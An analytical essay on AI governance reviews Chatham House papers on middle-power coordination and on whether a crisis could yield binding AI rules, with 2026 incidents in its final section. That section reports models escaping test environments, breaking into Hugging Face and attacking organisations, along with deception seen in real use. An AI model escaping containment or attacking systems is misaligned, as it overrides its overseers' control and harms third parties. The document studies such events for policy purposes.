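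They propose mandatory testing, openness about how the forces use AI, and a British role in shaping international rules, but they don't ask the government to break with its supplier. A year earlier, Wilkinson had asked whether the United Kingdom needed to tie itself so closely to American technology. By October 2026 she was writing about how to make those ties safer, which is a more useful question for a government already committed to them.

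### Whether middle powers can bargain together

Most writing on the subject in 2026 recommends that middle powers cooperate. The June comment on cyber threats argues that they can choose either alignment or coordination, and that only coordination leads to real agency. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, says that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that the United Kingdom should help them do it. Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) gave similar advice in August, recommending "coalitions of the willing" on different subjects, including during the British presidency of the G20.

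The main difficulty is scale. Chatham House puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. Canada has the same difficulty. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that Britain and Canada can avoid having to choose between superpowers and giant cloud companies only by combining their expertise, resources and standards.

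Chatham House identifies two shared interests that countries can use when they negotiate as a bloc with companies like Anthropic or OpenAI. The companies need governments, as customers, to trust them, and neither side wants a failure that disrupts whole economies. Countries can also share information about threats through the existing network of AI institutes, which includes Japan, Kenya, the EU and the United Kingdom. Switzerland, Singapore or the United Kingdom could host private channels for emergencies.

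One deal already shows middle powers trading with each other. On 24 August 2026 the United Kingdom became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, so it can train military AI on data from a real war. In return, Cole and Wilkinson explain, Ukraine gets support from British AI companies and researchers. Neither country needed permission from a superpower, but few others have anything as scarce to offer as Ukraine's battlefield data.

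A country can also try to make itself harder to ignore before it joins a coalition. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, gives the example of Vietnam, which wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 per cent in ten years. The British government has a Sovereign AI unit that invests in companies much as a venture capital firm would, though one of those companies, the drug designer Isomorphic Labs, grew out of Google's DeepMind.

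The main obstacle is that each member of a coalition may do better alone. A government that can get early access to the best model from Washington has little reason to wait for thirty others to agree on a common position. This seems to be what happened with Pax Silica. *Middle power AI agency*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, counts 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea. The EU joined in late June 2026, after France had at first opposed it. Brookings notes that suspicion of the United States was growing quickly, but that middle powers still default to American-led arrangements when they haven't built their own.

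A bloc's bargaining power also depends on what its members want to buy. A slightly older model may be good enough for a tax office or a school system, and a government can run an open-weight one itself. Chatham House considers this still a form of dependence, but much better than relying on a foreign company's closed system. Governments with this option can turn down a company's offer, so they can insist on good terms. But to defend against hackers who have the newest models, a government may need the newest models too, and in that case the companies can largely set the terms.

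## Could a crisis produce the AI rules that diplomacy has not?

Diplomats have produced declarations and advisory bodies on AI, but no binding limits on frontier models. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published on 30 March 2026, argues that a disaster could make such limits possible. Isabella Wilkinson is the third of its four authors, with Rowan Wilkinson, Alex Krasodomski and Francisco Javier Varela Sandoval. The paper doesn't credit sections to individual authors, so its arguments belong to all four.

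The paper is based on desk research and interviews with crisis experts in 2025. It identifies the interviewees only by number, so it is hard to judge how much weight their opinions deserve.

### Why a crisis might help

The argument starts from the barriers that made better summits look insufficient, mainly US–China rivalry and the weakness of governments relative to AI companies. In ordinary times governments can tolerate these barriers, because the harm from having no rules is uncertain and mostly in the future. A crisis makes the harm immediate. Leaders have to decide quickly, opponents find it harder to block them, and coordination starts to look less damaging than doing nothing.

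Political scientists call this kind of rare, highly visible shock a focusing event. It draws attention to a problem and makes policy change possible until attention fades and opponents of change regroup.

An AI crisis could begin with terrorists using a model to help design a pathogen, or with an autonomous weapon misidentifying a target and starting a war. Several large AI providers might also fail at once, taking down the banks, hospitals and food distributors that depend on them. The four authors expect one failure to trigger others, as when a cyberattack sets off a market panic.

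They say they don't want any of this to happen, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best". They would prefer states and companies to agree on rules in advance. But if a crisis comes, they expect it to produce rules of some kind, which they think prepared governments will be able to shape and the rest will have to accept.

### What decides whether rules follow

Many crises change nothing, and according to the paper, four factors determine which ones lead to change. The most basic is framing, meaning how people understand what happened. If an AI system fails at one bank and people blame bad management, the regulator fines the bank and does nothing more. Governments can justify a much stronger response if people see a danger to all banks. British ministers framed COVID-19 as a security threat, which gave them access to resources they could not otherwise have used.

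Somebody also needs the authority to act. Crises tend to concentrate power in a few officials or experts, who can get around the usual vetoes, but only while others accept their right to decide.

Those people then need institutional means to carry out their decisions, such as a legal mandate, an international forum or an emergency procedure. Crises rarely create these means, but they do speed up their use. Governments could agree on nuclear safety rules after the 1986 Chernobyl accident partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already gave them somewhere to negotiate.

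Finally, lasting rules need aligned incentives. A government can push through an emergency measure over the objections of companies and other states, but the measure probably won't last unless enough of them come to benefit from it.

### Three earlier crises

The paper's example of success is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets worldwide. Central banks and finance ministries responded with emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts. Governments then replaced an older forum with the Financial Stability Board, to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. New standards called Basel III required banks to hold more capital against losses. Regulators also began to score the largest banks, and any bank that scores above a threshold automatically gets closer supervision and a higher capital requirement.

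Rowan Wilkinson and colleagues credit this to four things: all the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, the necessary institutions existed, and a few of them had the power to act fast. The claim about experts is generous, since most regulators had not predicted the crisis. But they agreed fairly quickly on what had happened, which matters more for the argument.

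WannaCry, in May 2017, was a much smaller crisis. The ransomware, which encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run England's National Health Service, cost the service £92 million and did an estimated $8 billion of damage worldwide. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying a domain name.

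The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was new when WannaCry struck, but other organisations accepted its lead because it had the expertise. Much of the information-sharing was informal. The British government later centralised its response to cyber emergencies. Internationally, though, the attack changed very little, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready.

The paper uses COVID-19 as a warning that scale and urgency are not enough to produce cooperation. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of all excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Yet countries improvised, with policies ranging from voluntary measures in Sweden to mass quarantine in China, and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization (WHO) could advise governments but could not enforce its advice. Even the Pandemic Agreement that states adopted afterwards lacks binding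 commitments on fair access to vaccines.

The authors conclude from these cases that the most productive crisis would have an obvious cause, hurt all the major powers equally, and fall in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. They also conclude from WannaCry that narrow, technical crises are easier to handle than broad ones. These conditions are hard to meet together, because the crisis has to be big enough to frighten Washington and Beijing but narrow enough for specialists to manage. A failure of AI systems in international payments might qualify. An AI-designed pathogen probably wouldn't, since governments would argue about where it came from, as they did with COVID-19.

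### Disinformation and shared facts

Disputes about where a threat came from are central to the paper, because its authors think states can't coordinate without agreeing on basic facts. They write that trust in the media, governments and scientific institutions has fallen across democracies over the past two decades, and that people increasingly get their information from sources that contradict each other.

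Another difficulty is that governments rely on AI developers for information. Developers have commercial reasons not to disclose what their systems can do, and security reasons not to disclose the systems' flaws. If an AI agent damaged a power grid, a rival government would have little reason to believe the developer's account.

During the pandemic, a lack of evidence about the origin of the virus led to political division and conspiracy theories. Politicians made scientific advice partisan, and many people who distrusted their governments resisted emergency measures. False information, whether or not people spread it to deceive, made this worse.

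The paper's main remedy is joint attribution, in which several governments investigate an incident together and publicly name its cause. The UK and the EU did this in 2024 when they blamed Russia for malicious cyber activity. The paper also recommends that officials use simulated emergencies to practise explaining a crisis to the public, and that independent evidence be available early. It acknowledges that no attribution will convince everyone. A finding by allies would mostly convince other allies, and China is unlikely to accept a British and European verdict on a Chinese model. For that reason, the paper's suggestion that a wider body, such as the UN's scientific panel, should review how prevention failed looks more promising.

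The paper's note on Isabella Wilkinson lists "information integrity" among her subjects, but she does not appear to have written about generative AI and elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence from 2024 and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on election results and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. The Alan Turing Institute's analysis of elections in 2025 gives more reason for concern, describing people using AI for financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and disinformation that is harder to debunk.

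Both can be right, since people can misuse a tool widely without changing who wins an election. But a campaign lasts weeks, which gives journalists and opponents time to expose a fake. In the first hours of a crisis, when officials know little, a convincing fake could do more harm.

### What the paper would prepare

The best-known proposal is the off-the-shelf agreement, a treaty or protocol that states draft in advance to adopt quickly in a crisis. Its scope and main obligations would be fixed, but states could choose from separate modules to suit the emergency. Existing bodies would do as much of the enforcement as possible. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover financial shocks caused by AI.

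Such an agreement would contain red lines, meaning levels or types of AI risk that states have agreed in advance to treat as unacceptable. Crossing one would activate a protocol. If a model began helping people design biological weapons, for instance, states might have to report the threat to one another. In September 2025, more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts also called at the UN for global red lines.

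The paper says that states can start writing while deferring the hard questions about enforcement, who bears the costs, and limits on sovereignty. This is the proposal's weak point, because those questions are what block an agreement now. A draft that doesn't settle whether foreign inspectors may examine Chinese models would save some time in an emergency, but governments would still have to negotiate the most important part.

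Other recommendations don't depend on rivals agreeing. Governments could give AISIs, which now mostly test and advise, a formal role in emergencies. They could also pass laws that set out in advance which conditions trigger emergency powers. These powers, subject to the courts and transparency rules, might include demanding data from a company at short notice or temporarily restricting an AI system.

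Developers would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, along with "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when it starts producing dangerous output. They would also set up emergency lines to governments. Companies that fear helping their competitors could share anonymised incident reports.

The model for communication between rival governments is the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Such back-channels cost little and require almost no trust, since each side only has to believe that the other wants to avoid accidental escalation.

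### How strong is the argument?

The paper claims that fast progress towards binding global rules may have to wait for a crisis. Its separate claim that governments should prepare for a crisis anyway is much easier to accept, and would still be good advice if the first claim were wrong.

Three cases can't establish the first claim, especially when only one of them, the financial crisis, led to major international reform. Even that case doesn't fully support the paper's argument, because Basel III is a set of standards that national regulators choose to put into their own law, not a treaty. Most of the major financial centres have adopted it. The crisis therefore suggests that non-binding rules can work when national authorities enforce them, which is a more hopeful lesson for AI than the one the paper draws. Chernobyl, which did lead to binding conventions, would have been a better main example,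 but the paper gives it only a few sentences.

WannaCry is even weaker evidence of international change. The authors say that the attack helped clarify which targets are off-limits in cyberspace, such as hospitals. Yet diplomats had already written the UN norms on the subject, which a footnote in the paper dates to 2015, two years before the attack. WannaCry may still have made states take those norms more seriously.

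The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which the paper cites as a model of off-the-shelf drafting, presents a similar problem. It added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant chemicals, to the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer. American officials had a draft ready years before other governments supported the idea, and the amendment passed without any sudden disaster. It shows states using foresight to extend binding rules to a new problem, though a defender of the paper could answer that the protocol itself followed the alarming discovery of the ozone hole. The paper includes no full case study of rules that emerged without a crisis, so it cannot show how unusual this is.

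Chesterman and Hall (2026) make the opposing case in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, though they do not name the Chatham House paper. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI. In the week of the first UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, they argued that building guardrails is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage. They say that if the world waits for a crisis before building serious institutions, it will already have failed.

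They propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which willing states could start without the United States or China. It would maintain a shared base of evidence, support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, and help governments learn to regulate, but it would not license every model.

The two sides largely agree on the first steps. The four authors also want institutions built now, and they would start by expanding the existing network of AISIs, which Chesterman and Hall want their agency to build on. At first, the agency would mostly do the sort of limited coordination that the paper already considers possible. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a voluntary agency would gradually gain enough authority to restrain the most powerful developers. Chesterman and Hall are hopeful about this but don't explain how it would happen.

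Rules written in an emergency may also be bad. *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis*, a summary of a July 2026 workshop, warns that crisis conditions can erode accountability and lead to poorly considered decisions. It therefore calls for courts and transparency rules to limit emergency powers, but a frightened legislature can remove those limits as quickly as it grants the powers.

### The incidents of 2026

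Several incidents soon provided a partial test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In another case, involving users of the code-storage site GitHub, the UK's AI Security Institute said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, according to Fortune (2026).

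These incidents match one of the paper's scenarios, in which people have less control than they assumed, but the incidents did not become a focusing event. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) remarked in August that barely anyone had treated the OpenAI breach as a scandal. Nobody died and no markets froze, which would have held the public's attention. It was also unclear whom to blame. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, described to Fortune a shell game in which designers, deployers and customers can each point to someone else.

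The clearest official response came through an existing law, the EU's AI Act, as one would expect from the paper. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, and in October the European Commission asked both companies for details. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented this as the law's first real test.

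By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could start that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

But the Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both breaches happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. One possible answer is that the companies failed to assess risks properly while doing internal research. The dispute is a useful warning for anyone drafting an off-the-shelf agreement, who has to guess in advance what the emergency will look like.

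The United States responded with voluntary measures. By early September the White House had a review scheme that could give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). On 29 September companies signed an accord with President Trump. Neither measure is international or binds Chinese developers.

The paper describes firms with strong commercial reasons to resist costly rules. It did not anticipate that some companies would begin asking for measures to slow AI development. In July OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to create a coordinated way of slowing risky jumps in capability. Koopman (2026) reports in *Anthropic boss warns AI could 'outrun our ability' to control it* that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the development of its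 most powerful models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The companies still face the collective action problem that Isabella Wilkinson studies in her doctorate. Both said they had paused some work over safety concerns, and both resumed it after adding safeguards. But a company afraid to stop alone has a reason to want rules that also bind its rivals, so governments may get the industry's support more easily than the paper assumed in March.

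Beijing's position is less clear. The Straits Times reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. But Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

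Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a Chatham House comment from September, takes a position between the two. He says people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but nobody should use it to entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. This is a practical case of the framing problem from his own paper. The summer's known breaches all involved American companies, so Chinese officials could easily regard them as an American failure, which would be harder after a similar accident at a Chinese lab.
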